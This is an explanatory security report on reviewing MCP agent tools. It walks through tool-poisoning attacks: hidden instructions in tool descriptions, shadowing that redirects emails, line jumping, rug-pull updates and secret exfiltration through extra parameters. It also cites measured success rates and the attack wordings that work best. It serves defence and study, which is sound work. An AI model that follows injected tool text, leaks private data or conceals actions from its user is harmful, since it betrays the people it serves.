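# Security review of agent tools: descriptions, parameter schemas, data destinations and updates

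## How an agent tool reaches the model, and who controls each part

An agent tool is a function that a language model can choose to call, such as one that sends an email or queries a database. To call it, the model produces text that names the function and supplies the inputs, and ordinary software then runs the function. Many tools come from outside the organisation that uses them. Each comes with a description, a list of the inputs it accepts, a destination for those inputs, and a process by which its maker can change all of these later. Each of these can alter what an agent does or where its data ends up.

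A language model takes text and produces a continuation of it. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only what is in its context window, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and whatever the tools have added. A model "reads" something when that text is in the window while the model produces its output. The application can label each passage with its origin, and developers train models to give some origins more weight than others. But all the text forms one sequence, and any part of it can affect the output.

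Without tools, a model can only suggest steps for a person to carry out, as *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes, and the results never return to the model. In an agent, the application around the model picks out each tool call, carries it out, puts the result into the context window and lets the model continue, often for many rounds.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools offered by separate programs. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. The current specification is dated 2026-07-28. Its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main programming libraries.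 Automated systems download such libraries repeatedly, so this figure is a loose guide to the number of users, but the protocol is plainly in wide use.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the AI application that lists and calls them. The application creates one client for each server. The protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor, which runs two clients when it is connected to an error-tracking service and a server for local files.

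### One call, from listing to result

Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the specification's chapter on tools, gives a harmless example that shows most of the path a tool takes to the model. A server offers one tool, which reports the weather. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` message. Earlier versions required a handshake before this, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records its removal, so `tools/list` can now be the first message a client sends.

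The server's reply contains the tool definition, which is everything the tool's provider tells the client about the tool. Here it consists of the name `get_weather`, the title "Weather Information Provider", a one-line description, a link to an icon, and an input schema. The input schema (also called a parameter schema) is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts. This one has a single entry, a required text input named `location` and described as "City name or zip code".

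Next, the application combines this definition with those from every other connected server into one registry that the model can access. Hasan et al. (2026) diagram a workflow in which the definition goes into the model's prompt together with the user's question. Some applications with many servers hold definitions back until they seem relevant. Otherwise, the provider's text is in the context window before anyone asks about the weather, and it stays there even if the model never uses the tool.

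Suppose the user now asks about New York. Using only the tool's definition, the model produces a call containing the name `get_weather` and `location` set to "New York". *Do stricter MCP tool schemas increase agent reliability?* (Fox, 2026) points out that an agent has no information about a tool's internals, so a model that receives a wrong description has nothing to check it against at this point. The call is only structured text, so software can compare it with the schema before anything runs. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, treats the schema as a contract for this check.

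A person may get to see the call before it leaves the application. The MCP specification recommends that someone always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the user the inputs before sending them to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. Both recommendations are worded with "SHOULD", so a client can conform to MCP without following them.

The client then sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and input. The server returns a line of text with the weather in New York, 72°F and partly cloudy. The application adds this line to the conversation, and the model writes its answer. The server presumably looked up a forecast somewhere, but the result doesn't show where, or what else the server did.

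Instead of returning a result, the server may also respond to a call by requesting further input. The client then collects the answer and sends the call again. In the specification's example, the weather tool requests the user's GitHub username, which has no obvious use in a forecast. The example is meant only to show the message format, but it also shows that a server can request data beyond the inputs in a tool's definition.

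### The fields of a tool definition

The tool author writes all seven fields that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification lists in a tool definition. In the MCP library for Ruby, for instance, the author types the name, description, schemas and annotations into the server's code, and the server sends them on request. Who reads them varies between applications, because MCP governs only the exchange of context and leaves each application to decide how to use the model. The last two columns below therefore give the usual case, inferred from the purpose that the specification assigns to each field and from published accounts of what clients pass on.

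| Field | What it holds | Who writes it | Does the model usually read it? | Does the user usually see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | The identifier that the model uses in a call | Tool author; the client may add a prefix | Yes | Mainly when there is no title |
| `title` | A display name | Tool author | No | Yes |
| `description` | Free text on what the tool does and when to use it | Tool author | Yes | Sometimes, on a settings or approval screen |
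| `icons` | Images, or links to images | Tool author | No | Yes, where the client displays icons |
| `inputSchema` | The inputs, with their types, limits and explanations | Tool author | Yes, explanations included | Rarely; a careful client shows the values in each call |
| `outputSchema` | The expected structure of the result | Tool author | Sometimes; the client can check results against it | Rarely |
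| `annotations` | Labels for the tool's behaviour, such as read-only or destructive | Tool author | Usually not; the client acts on them | Indirectly, through confirmation prompts |

The user and the model get different views of the same tool. A person who approves `get_weather` may have seen a title and a picture of a sun, while the model works from the description and the input schema. The specification calls the description "human-readable", which is a little misleading because the model reads it most often. The comments in the Model Context Protocol's Python library (*v2026_07_28*) more accurately compare it to a "hint" that can improve a model's understanding of the tool. The tool's author has almost complete control over the format of this hint. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) describes the free text as loosely constrained by design, because that helps the ecosystem grow.

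Annotations take effect without passing through the model. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, notes that an agent usually receives names, descriptions and input schemas but no indication of whether a tool reads or modifies data. If a provider supplies annotations, the client uses them. Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a client that might let a read-only tool from a trusted server run without asking, but require confirmation for a destructive one. Annotations can therefore determine whether a human sees the call at all.

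A tool's `name` need only be unique within its server, so two servers can each offer a tool named `search`. The specification advises clients to tell such tools apart, for example with a prefix that identifies the server. It warns against using the server's self-declared name for this, because another server may declare the same one.

GenMCP, a programming library that takes its types from the official schema, lists an eighth field in a tool definition, `_meta`, for additional data. Granados shows a version of `get_weather` whose `_meta` field points to an interactive dashboard, which the application fetches from the server and displays. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the application shows such interfaces in a sandboxed frame, and tools declare them in advance so that the application can review them before anything runs. Separately from its tool definitions, a server can also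 supply "instructions", a general text about itself that a client may pass on to the model. A reviewer who copies only the tool descriptions will miss both the `_meta` field and these instructions.

### Local servers, remote servers and the parties behind them

How easily someone can change these words after approval depends on where the server runs. A local server is a program on the deployer's machine, and the application exchanges messages with it directly. The deployer has a copy of the code, can inspect it and can stop it from changing. But the code runs with whatever access the machine gives it, which may include files and passwords unrelated to the tool.

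A remote server is a service that someone else runs and that the client reaches over the web. Its operator can change a tool's definition, or the code behind it, at any time without changing any files on the deployer's side. The specification also lets a server vary its list of tools according to the credentials sent with a request, so an administrator who checks the list under one account may not see what a colleague gets under another.

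"Local" describes only where the code runs. A local weather server still has to get its forecast from an outside source, and it may well send the city name to that source.

Several parties are involved with either kind of server. The tool author writes the code and the definition. For a local server, the author usually uploads the code to a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, and other people's machines download it from there. Anyone who gains control of the author's registry account can also publish a new version. A remote server has a server operator, who may or may not be the author. The client maker builds the AI application and decides which fields the model reads and which calls need a human's consent. The deployer is the person or organisation that connects the tool to an agent and is responsible for the result. The user types the question, and often doesn't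 know which tools are connected. One party can fill several of these roles. For example, a programmer who installs a file server on a laptop is both deployer and user, and a company that runs a server for its own product is both author and operator.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) partly separates servers. Each client communicates with exactly one server, and the protocol makes the client responsible for maintaining security boundaries between servers. But the definitions from all these servers can end up in the same context window.

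### Prompt injection and the trust surface

Prompt injection is text from an outside party that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. "Operator" here means the organisation that runs the agent, not the one that runs a server. Text that the model ignores is a failed attempt at prompt injection.

Some instructions in a tool's definition are legitimate advice, not injections. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that runs any database query, including ones that delete data, and adds, "Prefer the execute_sql_readonly tool if possible." This is sensible advice from a provider about its own tools, and the description field exists to carry it. But a model that emailed a customer file because of an instruction in a description would be treating the provider as its user. The problem is that both kinds of instruction arrive in the same field. Injected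 text in a tool's definition is usually called tool poisoning.

A reviewer needs a broader concept than this, because a tool can do harm without any injected text. A tool's trust surface is made up of the parts that someone other than the deployer controls and that can change what the agent does or where data goes. For `get_weather` on a remote server, the trust surface clearly includes the description, input schema, code and returned forecast, but other parts are harder to classify.

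The provider chooses the tool's icon, which the model usually never receives. An icon embedded in the definition as a plain PNG can change almost nothing, although a copied logo could help to win a user's approval. A linked icon is a minor part of the trust surface, because displaying it sends a request to the image's host, which learns the machine's network address and the time. One image format, SVG, can also contain executable JavaScript. The comments in the Python library accordingly advise taking precautions with SVG files and checking that icons come from a trusted domain.

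The error messages that a tool's server returns are part of the tool, because the server writes them to change what the agent does next. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that clients pass errors from a tool's execution to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. Its example is an error for a departure date that is not in the future, which the model should correct by calling the tool again with a different date. Errors that the client generates itself, such as a notice that it lost the connection, are not part of the tool. The specification recommends making these local errors clearly distinguishable from errors sent by the other side.

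The command that launches a local server is harder to classify. In a sample configuration from the tutorial *MCP architecture explained*, the entry for a remote server contains a web address, while the entry for a local one contains a command that uses `npx`, a program that can download a package from the npm registry and run it. The deployer controls this command, so by the definition it is off the trust surface. But the sample names a package without a version, so the registry and whoever publishes there partly determine which code runs. If the deployer names an exact version, they can no longer change that choice, but the code is still not the deployer's own and someone still has to review it.

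The last case is a tool that the deployer wrote itself. Its definition and its own code are off the trust surface, since no outsider controls them. But the deployer rarely writes everything the tool depends on. The tool may use packages from a registry, or it may call an outside service. If a weather tool calls an outside forecast service, that service receives the city name and the text it returns enters the context window, just as would happen with a tool on a stranger's server.

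## Why a tool's definition, destinations and updates belong in security review

On 30 June 2026 Microsoft Incident Response, which investigates cyberattacks, published a scenario in which an approved tool leaks a company's financial records. The company's finance team builds an agent to help its analysts handle supplier invoices. The agent has three tools: one reads the list of approved suppliers, one handles email with them, and one, from an outside provider, checks their bank details against a reference database. The team's lead service owner reviews the outside provider's server and approves it for production use, but nobody carries out a separate security review.

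The attack has four phases. First, a developer pushes an update to the outside server. The tool's name and user-facing summary stay the same, but the description that the model reads now has instructions hidden among its formatting advice. They tell the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to its next bank-details check, supposedly to help detect fraud. Second, the new description takes effect without anyone approving it, because the company's configuration doesn't require approval for changed descriptions. Third, an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, and the agent follows the hidden instructions while answering it. Fourth, the server returns a plausible "validated" response and sends the invoice summary to an address the attacker controls. The analyst sees an ordinary answer, and under default settings there may be no alert.

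Each of the agent's actions looks legitimate on its own. The team had approved the tool, the database query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the outgoing call went to a server on the company's permitted list. The attack doesn't depend on a bug in Copilot, the Microsoft product the agent runs on. But the approval covered a service that checks bank details, and nobody looked at its description again after the update.

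Microsoft calls this an attack pattern and names no victim, so the finance team and its thirty invoices are illustrations. The company says the pattern reflects techniques that the security firm Invariant Labs first disclosed in April 2025. It also says these techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, but gives no cases or counts. The scenario is therefore good evidence of how such an attack would work, but not of how often one happens.

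### From a changed description to a redirected agent

Microsoft concludes that a change to a tool's description is equivalent to a change in the agent's instructions. An agent's main instructions are in its system prompt, the text in which its developer sets out the agent's role and rules. Few companies would let an outsider edit that text without telling them. The case for giving tool definitions the same protection rests on five premises:

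- Text in the context window can change what a model does.
- A tool's definition enters the context window before the model calls the tool.
- Someone outside the organisation writes the definition and can rewrite it.
- The agent has access that the tool itself lacks.
- Ordinary checks of code and permissions do not cover this text.

Telling a model to treat everything outside its explicit instructions as data doesn't prevent prompt injection, according to Simon Willison, who coined the term. Replying to a commenter who suggested this in the Hacker News discussion *Poison everywhere* (Bogdanp, 2025), he wrote that "everything ends up in the same stream of tokens", the units of text that a model processes. He compared the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's data to the database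 separately, but language models have no equivalent. Another commenter proposed screening every input with a second model, and Willison answered that an attacker can always find text that fools the screening model first. It is hard to prove that this is always possible, and models differ in how often they follow injected text. But the attack only has to work some of the time, since it is repeated in every conversation that includes the poisoned description.

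An application that loads a tool's definition only when the tool seems relevant protects unrelated conversations. This would not have protected the finance team, because a question about a supplier would make a supplier-checking tool seem relevant.

Whether an outsider can rewrite a tool's definition depends on the tool. One commenter in the thread Bogdanp started argued that people who control their own server and supply chain don't have this problem, which is true of definitions. Another replied that remote servers are worse than installed code, because the deployer can neither audit them nor control their updates. The definition is the only part of a remote tool that the deployer can always read, because the server has to send it to the client.

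An attacker has a reason to target the text because the agent has wider access. In Microsoft's scenario, the agent can query the invoice database but the outside server cannot. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol write that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the level of risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. The bank-details tool provided the instructions and the way out, and the company's database provided the private data, so a reviewer who assessed either tool alone could have approved it.

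Ordinary checks can miss harmful text in a tool's description. Code reviewers look for harmful operations, and permission reviewers check what a program or user may access. The harmful part of this attack is an English paragraph in a field meant for documentation. As TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026) notes, the risk is not malicious code execution. One commenter in Bogdanp's thread objected that none of this is new, since browsers, Android apps and browser extensions all expose sensitive actions to third parties, and the answer has always been fine-grained permissions and good audit trails. Tight permissions would limit the loss, since an agent that couldn't read unpaid invoices couldn't leak them. But an agent for invoice analysts needs to read invoices, and a permission system that allows a query for legitimate work will also allow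 it when the purpose is dishonest.

Microsoft's word "equivalent" slightly overstates the case. Models learn to weigh text by its origin, so a sentence in a tool description may well influence the agent less than the same sentence in the system prompt. But the scrutiny a text needs depends on whether it can redirect the agent and who can change it, not on whether it has equal influence. The deployer has far less control over a provider's description than over its own system prompt.

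### Harm through code and harm through text

Willison himself doubted that the findings discussed in that thread, by the security company CyberArk, added much. He wrote that any tool a person installs could already do terrible things, especially in combination with other tools, and advised, "Be careful what you install!" If a malicious server can steal files through its code, it seems odd to worry about the wording of its tool descriptions.

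For a local server with full access to the machine, he is largely right. Its code can read the user's files and send them elsewhere without any help from a model, and a reviewer who studied only the description would miss that risk. The description may still add risk, because the agent may hold logins to email or databases that the server's code cannot easily use.

A remote server's code, by contrast, cannot open the deployer's files or query the deployer's database. The provider gets only what the agent sends, so it has to influence the agent to get more. The same is true of a local server in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can access. The sandbox prevents the server's code from reading private files, but the server's description still reaches a model outside the sandbox, and that model may have another tool that reads them. The attacks can therefore still succeed,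 although a commenter in the thread claimed that running the server in a sandbox "trivially" prevents them. In Microsoft's scenario, the invoices got out even though the outside server was on a separate machine, which isolated it from the company's files at least as well as a sandbox would have.

Willison's advice also concerns installation. Care at that point is necessary, but it can't cover text written later. The finance team could have read every word of the original description and found nothing wrong, because the attacker had not yet changed it. Another participant raised a similar case, in which a legitimate tool starts returning malicious error messages after someone breaks into its server.

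### The parallel cases for destinations and updates

A tool can also leak data without any injected text, so reviewing its definition addresses only part of the problem. If the bank-details service had kept its accurate description but forwarded every supplier's account number to a data broker, the data would have leaked without any error by the model. For example, an ordinary code change made the postmark-mcp package secretly copy its users' emails to an outside address.

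Security review should cover a tool's destinations, meaning every party that receives data because of a call, because a call hands its inputs to the server and the server's operator then decides who else receives them. Neither the result nor the definition has to reveal this onward transfer, and the deployer's network controls cover only the first connection. The finance company's list of permitted servers worked as designed, and the data went to the approved provider. But the list did not restrict where the provider's server sent the data next, and that server sent the invoice summary to the attacker's address. A reviewer therefore has to ask what happens to the data after the first recipient has it, and what limits apply if the provider's answer is false.

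Security review is still needed when a contract governs how an outside service uses a company's data. Companies routinely send data under such contracts, and a commenter in Bogdanp's thread put commercial MCP services under the same "terms of service umbrella". A contract helps when the provider is honest, but it usually describes the data the company expects to send, such as one supplier's bank details. An agent chooses what to put in each call, and in the scenario it sent data on up to thirty invoices, which nobody drafting a contract for checking bank details would have anticipated.

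Updates belong in security review because an approval covers only the content the reviewer examined. If the provider can replace that content and the client accepts the replacement without asking, the approval can stay on file after it no longer applies to the tool in use. A harmful replacement of this kind is known as a rug pull. TechRepublic concludes that approval can't be a one-time checkpoint. It recommends storing descriptions, schemas and permissions at deployment, so that any later difference triggers a review before the tool is used in sensitive work.

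Refusing all updates would be a mistake too, because updates also repair security holes. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, recommends pinning tools to the exact version the deployer approved, while other security advice tells deployers to upgrade affected software to the latest version. A deployer can follow both by having someone review the new version before moving the pin. If nobody has that job, the deployer must either keep running old code with known holes or switch to unreviewed code.

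### Microsoft's principles, and what confirmation can do

Microsoft draws three governance principles from its scenario. The first is to treat every MCP server as part of the supply chain, the outside products a company's systems depend on. A company should keep an inventory of approved publishers, read tool descriptions during security review instead of relying on names, and require a documented owner for each third-party server before production use. The second is to treat tool descriptions as system prompts. Whenever a tool description changes for a critical agent, the company should review the change and look for commands in a field meant for documentation.

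The third principle is "least agency, not just least privilege". Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs. Least agency also limits how much an agent may do with that access on its own. Microsoft advises companies to switch off blanket access to all of a server's tools, require human approval for high-impact actions, and record normal behaviour so that a new destination or an unusual input stands out. This principle is the most useful of the three against the invoice attack because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the bad paragraph. If the inputs are monitored, a summary of thirty invoices in a bank-details check is easy to notice.

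Tool definitions need review even when a person can see and refuse each call. The Model Context Protocol only recommends giving people that option, and even a client that asks every time may show too little. In a CyberArk example that Willison liked, a tool is described as adding two numbers but has a third input whose name is a request for the contents of a private key file. The tool would look harmless in a client that displays only the description.

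Confirmation works better when the client shows the full inputs. An analyst who saw thirty invoices attached to a question about one supplier might well refuse. However, the analyst would have to read the inputs closely on every call, including the hundredth bank-details check of the week, and most companies would not class a lookup as a high-impact action. People also rely on what the agent tells them. Sotiropoulos describes a case in which an attacker plants false information in an assistant's memory. The assistant then reports that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and the finance operator approves a fraudulent payment. Like Microsoft's example, this is an illustration, but the weakness is plausible because the user's judgement depends on information from the same agent that the attacker has misled. Confirmation is useful as a second barrier, and it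 works best when someone has already established what a normal call looks like, which is part of a review.

### Whether the review is worth its cost

Review takes staff time and delays tools that people want, and most tools may be harmless. Microsoft's post has no figures on how often these attacks happen or what they cost, and estimates of how many tools are malicious vary with the sample and the definition. The people issuing the warnings also often have something to sell. Microsoft's advice relies heavily on Microsoft products, and one participant in Bogdanp's thread dismissed the CyberArk article as coming from "yet another company trying to sell you a security product".

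These points suggest that not every tool needs a full review. A weather tool can do little harm beyond giving a wrong forecast if its agent has no private data and no power to act. A ten-minute check would be enough, as long as someone reviews the tool again if the agent later gains access to email. The finance agent's tools do need a full review, because together they complete Willison's trifecta, and a single leak could expose what the company owes to dozens of suppliers.

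Most of the effort in a review goes into human reading, but not all of the work requires it. Software can easily compare a tool's current definition with the approved one, so a person has to read only the differences. This matters more as the number of agents grows. Microsoft cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that active business agents will rise from 28.6 million in 2025 to more than 2.2 billion in 2030. Projections like this are often far off, but even a tenth of that growth would make it impractical to reread every tool by hand.

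### Who has to do the checking

A dispute between a security company and Anthropic shows how easily each party can leave this job to another. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported what the company called a critical, systemic vulnerability in MCP. The problem is in the command that starts a local server, not the tool's description. The official MCP libraries run whatever command the application passes to them.

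ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* explains how the researchers discovered the problem. They were studying GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users supply the command for a custom MCP server. They found that the machine would run any command they entered. Even when no MCP server started and the user got an error message, the command had already run.

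OX Security says it executed commands on six live production platforms and that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable. The six platforms are the stronger evidence, because 200,000 is an upper estimate. The company wanted Anthropic to change the official libraries to run only commands on an approved list, or only those declared in advance in a manifest. It argued that one such change would protect every project built on the libraries.

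Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company said it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to ITPro, Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this way of connecting servers and to stress that developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX Security replied that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to find and fix the same flaw. The Model Context Protocol's security policy lists attacks over this kind of local connection among the intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities.

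Anthropic's position makes sense for a programmer who edits a configuration file on their own laptop. A program that exists to start other programs must run the command it receives, and the programmer who gives permission owns the machine at risk. The position makes much less sense for a website where a stranger can type the command, because the stranger gives the "permission" and the website's owner suffers the damage. The statement also refers to a change to a file, which is only one of the routes that OX Security reported. OX Security says that an attack on the code editor Windsurf needed no user interaction.

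OX Security's remedy, a list of allowed commands, also has limits. Upsonic, one of the ten products in its table, already had such a list, and the researchers got around it by passing extra arguments to a permitted program. An approved list would stop many attacks, but developers would still need to check what goes into the command. OX Security also advises people to install servers only from official directories. Yet it reports that nine of the eleven MCP registries it tested accepted its malicious test entry, so a registry listing doesn't prove that anyone has reviewed the tool.

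The outcome of this dispute changes little for tool definitions. Even if the official libraries ran only approved commands, they would still deliver a poisoned description from a remote server, since the client never starts that server. Asking the user for permission would stop it only if the user saw the new text and understood it. The provider could check its own definitions, but it may be the attacker or an attacker's victim. Only the deployer knows which other tools the agent has and what data they can reach, so the deployer has to do the check, however the blame should be divided. Microsoft requires a documented owner for each third-party server, which is one way to assign the check to a named person.

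### Where OWASP's lists place these risks

Security teams often organise their reviews around lists from OWASP, an open community that ranks common software risks. Two of these lists apply to agent tools. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications appeared in December 2025. OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 experts contributed, and that a board with members from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. The MCP Top 10 is still in beta release and pilot testing, according to OWASP's project page, so its categories may change.

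Microsoft assigns the invoice scenario to two categories in the agentic list. ASI02, on tool misuse, covers agents that use legitimate tools in harmful ways. ASI04 covers the agentic supply chain, which in Microsoft's summary includes tampered tools, registries and update channels. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates ASI04 with an attack on a GitHub tool. In Sotiropoulos's version, malicious metadata or inputs cause the tool to return text that suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own GitHub credentials. As in the invoice scenario, the agent uses its own access to follow instructions from outside.

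The table below matches the risks in this area to the wording of both lists.

| Risk | Agentic list | MCP list |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a tool definition | ASI04 (supply chain); ASI01 (goal hijack) for the effect on the agent | MCP03 (tool poisoning) |
| Harmful calls to legitimate tools | ASI02 (tool misuse) | MCP06 (prompt injection), where injected text causes the call |
| Data reaching an unreviewed destination | No category of its own | No category of its own; MCP10 (over-sharing) is the nearest |
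| A harmful update | ASI04 | MCP04 (supply chain); MCP03 if the update changes the tool's text |
| A user approving a misleading request | ASI09 (human-agent trust) | No category of its own |
| Tools outside the approval process, or without logs | No category of its own | MCP09 (shadow servers); MCP08 (lack of audit) |

The gap in coverage of data destinations matters most to a reviewer. Both lists mainly cover data theft that follows from another failure, such as a hijacked goal or a stolen password. MCP10 comes closest to covering destinations, but it concerns information that leaks between tasks, users or agents through shared context. None of these descriptions fits well when a provider quietly passes ordinary inputs to another company. A team that uses the lists as its only checklist could approve such a provider without asking where the data goes.

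Sources also differ on what "tool poisoning" means. OWASP's MCP03 uses it for any compromise of a tool or its outputs, whereas most writers on MCP mean injected text in the definition. The academic *MCP-38 Threat Taxonomy* (2026) claims that earlier work doesn't adequately capture poisoned descriptions or trust that changes over time. If that means nobody had listed poisoned descriptions, the claim is too strong, because OWASP already had a category named after tool poisoning. The claim is fairer for changing trust, because both OWASP lists put tools that turn harmful after approval under the broader category of supply-chain attacks.

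## Descriptions as instructions to the model

Prompt injection in a tool's definition is called "tool poisoning". The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which used it for malicious instructions in a description that the model can see but the user can't. Microsoft's invoice scenario is an example.

An injected instruction can also reach the model through a tool's result, such as a web page it fetched. A reviewer can read a tool's whole definition before deployment but can't review its results in advance, because they arrive only after a call and may contain text from someone with no connection to the tool. Attackers also have to write the two kinds of injection differently. According to *MCP-ITP* (2026), most methods designed for tool results lose their effect when the same instructions go into a description.

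A badly written description isn't necessarily an injection. If the whole description of `get_weather` were "gets information", a model might call the tool for share prices, or overlook it when someone asks about rain. The agent would do the user's job badly, but it wouldn't take on a job for anyone else. Reviewers can't see the provider's intent, so they have to tell the two cases apart by what the text directs the model to do. *MCP*, from the security blog Embrace The Red, gives a harmless example in which the description of a small test tool asks the model to make a joke before calling it. This is still an injection, because the user didn't ask for the joke and the tool doesn't need it.

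### How a description acts before any call

Once the client has put a description into the context window, it can affect everything the model writes, including calls to other tools. The security company Trail of Bits calls attacks that exploit this "line jumping", because they take effect before a user approves a call.

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) describes a test tool that supposedly reported on the user's computer. Its description falsely stated that the computer ran an unusual operating system that required a certain prefix on every command. The prefix was itself a command that would open the user's files to everyone else on the machine. The description also listed questions, such as how much disk space was free, for which the model should follow this rule without calling the tool. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction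 when they used other tools. The company gives no success rates, so the test shows only that the attack could work in spring 2025.

Asking the user to approve each call gives little protection here, because the model never calls the poisoned tool. The user sees a request to run a command through a tool they already trust. Trail of Bits points out that people often consult an assistant near the limits of their expertise, where they are least likely to notice a harmful addition. Several AI code editors also let users turn off approval for commands.

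Separation between servers also gives little protection, because the model reads all their tool definitions together and can follow one server's instructions using another server's tools. A provider whose only tool adds two numbers can therefore influence what the agent does with email, files or a database.

### Invariant Labs' demonstration

Invariant Labs demonstrated this in Cursor, an AI code editor, in April 2025. In the first experiment, a malicious server offered a tool that added two numbers and had a third input for text. The tool's description contained instructions to read a configuration file and a private login key, put their contents into the third input, and keep the user occupied with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor's agent did all of this. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input even when expanded, so the user couldn't notice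 the key.

For the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send emails and to a malicious one that again offered an addition tool. Invariant Labs wrote in the addition tool's description that the email tool must send every message to one particular address, supposedly to avoid a technical fault, and that the agent must not mention this. When the user asked for an email to a named person, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead. This attack, which Invariant Labs calls "shadowing", did not require anyone to use the addition tool. The only trace in the log was the wrong recipient in the trusted email tool's inputs.

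These are two staged attacks on one client, and the company that staged them sells security products for agents. They show that tool poisoning is possible but not how often it works.

### MCPTox and the models of mid-2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) carried out the first large measurement, *MCPTox*, starting from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. For each test, they used language models to help write a poisoned extra tool, which they added to the list of tools the agent received from a server. They then gave the agent an innocent request and recorded the calls it tried to make. An attack counted as successful only if the agent chose one of the server's legitimate tools for the harmful act. The number of cases is 1,348 in the preprint's abstract, 1,497 when its breakdown by type is added up, and 1,312 in a later citation.

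The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 20 agents. The average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (70.2%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was near the average at 34.3%, and Qwen3-14b without reasoning had the lowest rate, 5.1%.

The most effective attacks altered an input to a call that the user wanted, as in the redirected email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks in which a request for the poisoned tool triggered a harmful call to another tool succeeded 36.7% of the time, and those that added a harmful step to an unrelated request succeeded 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that an altered input is harder for a model to detect because the call itself still matches what the user asked for. It is presumably also harder for a person to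 notice in a confirmation dialog.

The models rarely recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually simply ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of failures, it called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a success, but it might still be useful to a real attacker because the call goes to the attacker's server.

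In the smaller experiment that is most useful for a reviewer, they took attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark for injection through tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it, while texts written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.0% without. The effective texts included a condition for when to act, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for it, whereas the InjecAgent texts had only the action. Marking the text as important raised the average success rate by only 2.0 percentage points, and telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions raised it by only 2.6. A reviewer should therefore worry more about calmly worded conditions, such as a sentence that begins "Before any file operation", than about emphasis such as capital letters.

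Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. Reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four Qwen3 models by 22 to 35 points, but larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8b. These figures describe models available by mid-2025, and later tests found quite different results for some of their successors.

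### The cross-framework study of July 2026

An agent framework, a programming library for building agents, often sits between the MCP server and the model. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), of the software company Dynatrace, asked whether frameworks offer any protection of their own. They ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 set-ups, 9,720 combinations in all. Eleven set-ups were frameworks, and the twelfth called the models directly for comparison.

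Unlike Wang and colleagues, they let the tools run. Each agent had a legitimate server with tools for reading files and sending web requests, a malicious server with poisoned definitions, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate server stood in for the attacker's and recorded everything it received. Of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks.

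"Successful" covers three outcomes here. In 255 runs, or 2.8% of all scored runs, the secret demonstrably reached the attacker's stand-in. In another 487, a request arrived there without the secret. In the other 1,371, the agent made a call that served the attack, but no request arrived. The 2.8% rate of verified theft understates the danger, because in 1,067 runs the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which only recorded the call. A real malicious server would have received whatever was in that call.

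Shaikh and Montaruli identify three main places where an attacker can put text: the description, the explanations in the input schema, and the tool's response. They placed 26 of their scenarios in the description because every framework exposes it. Direct poisoning of the description succeeded 27.2% of the time. Among the broad classes of attack they compare, attacks on a call's inputs had the highest success rate, 51.9%, while attacks using annotations succeeded 24.3% of the time. Instructions in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs. Instructions in Chinese or German, presented as a compliance requirement, were a narrower technique but succeeded 66.0% of the time, more often than any broad class. A reviewer should therefore get any foreign-language passage in a description translated.

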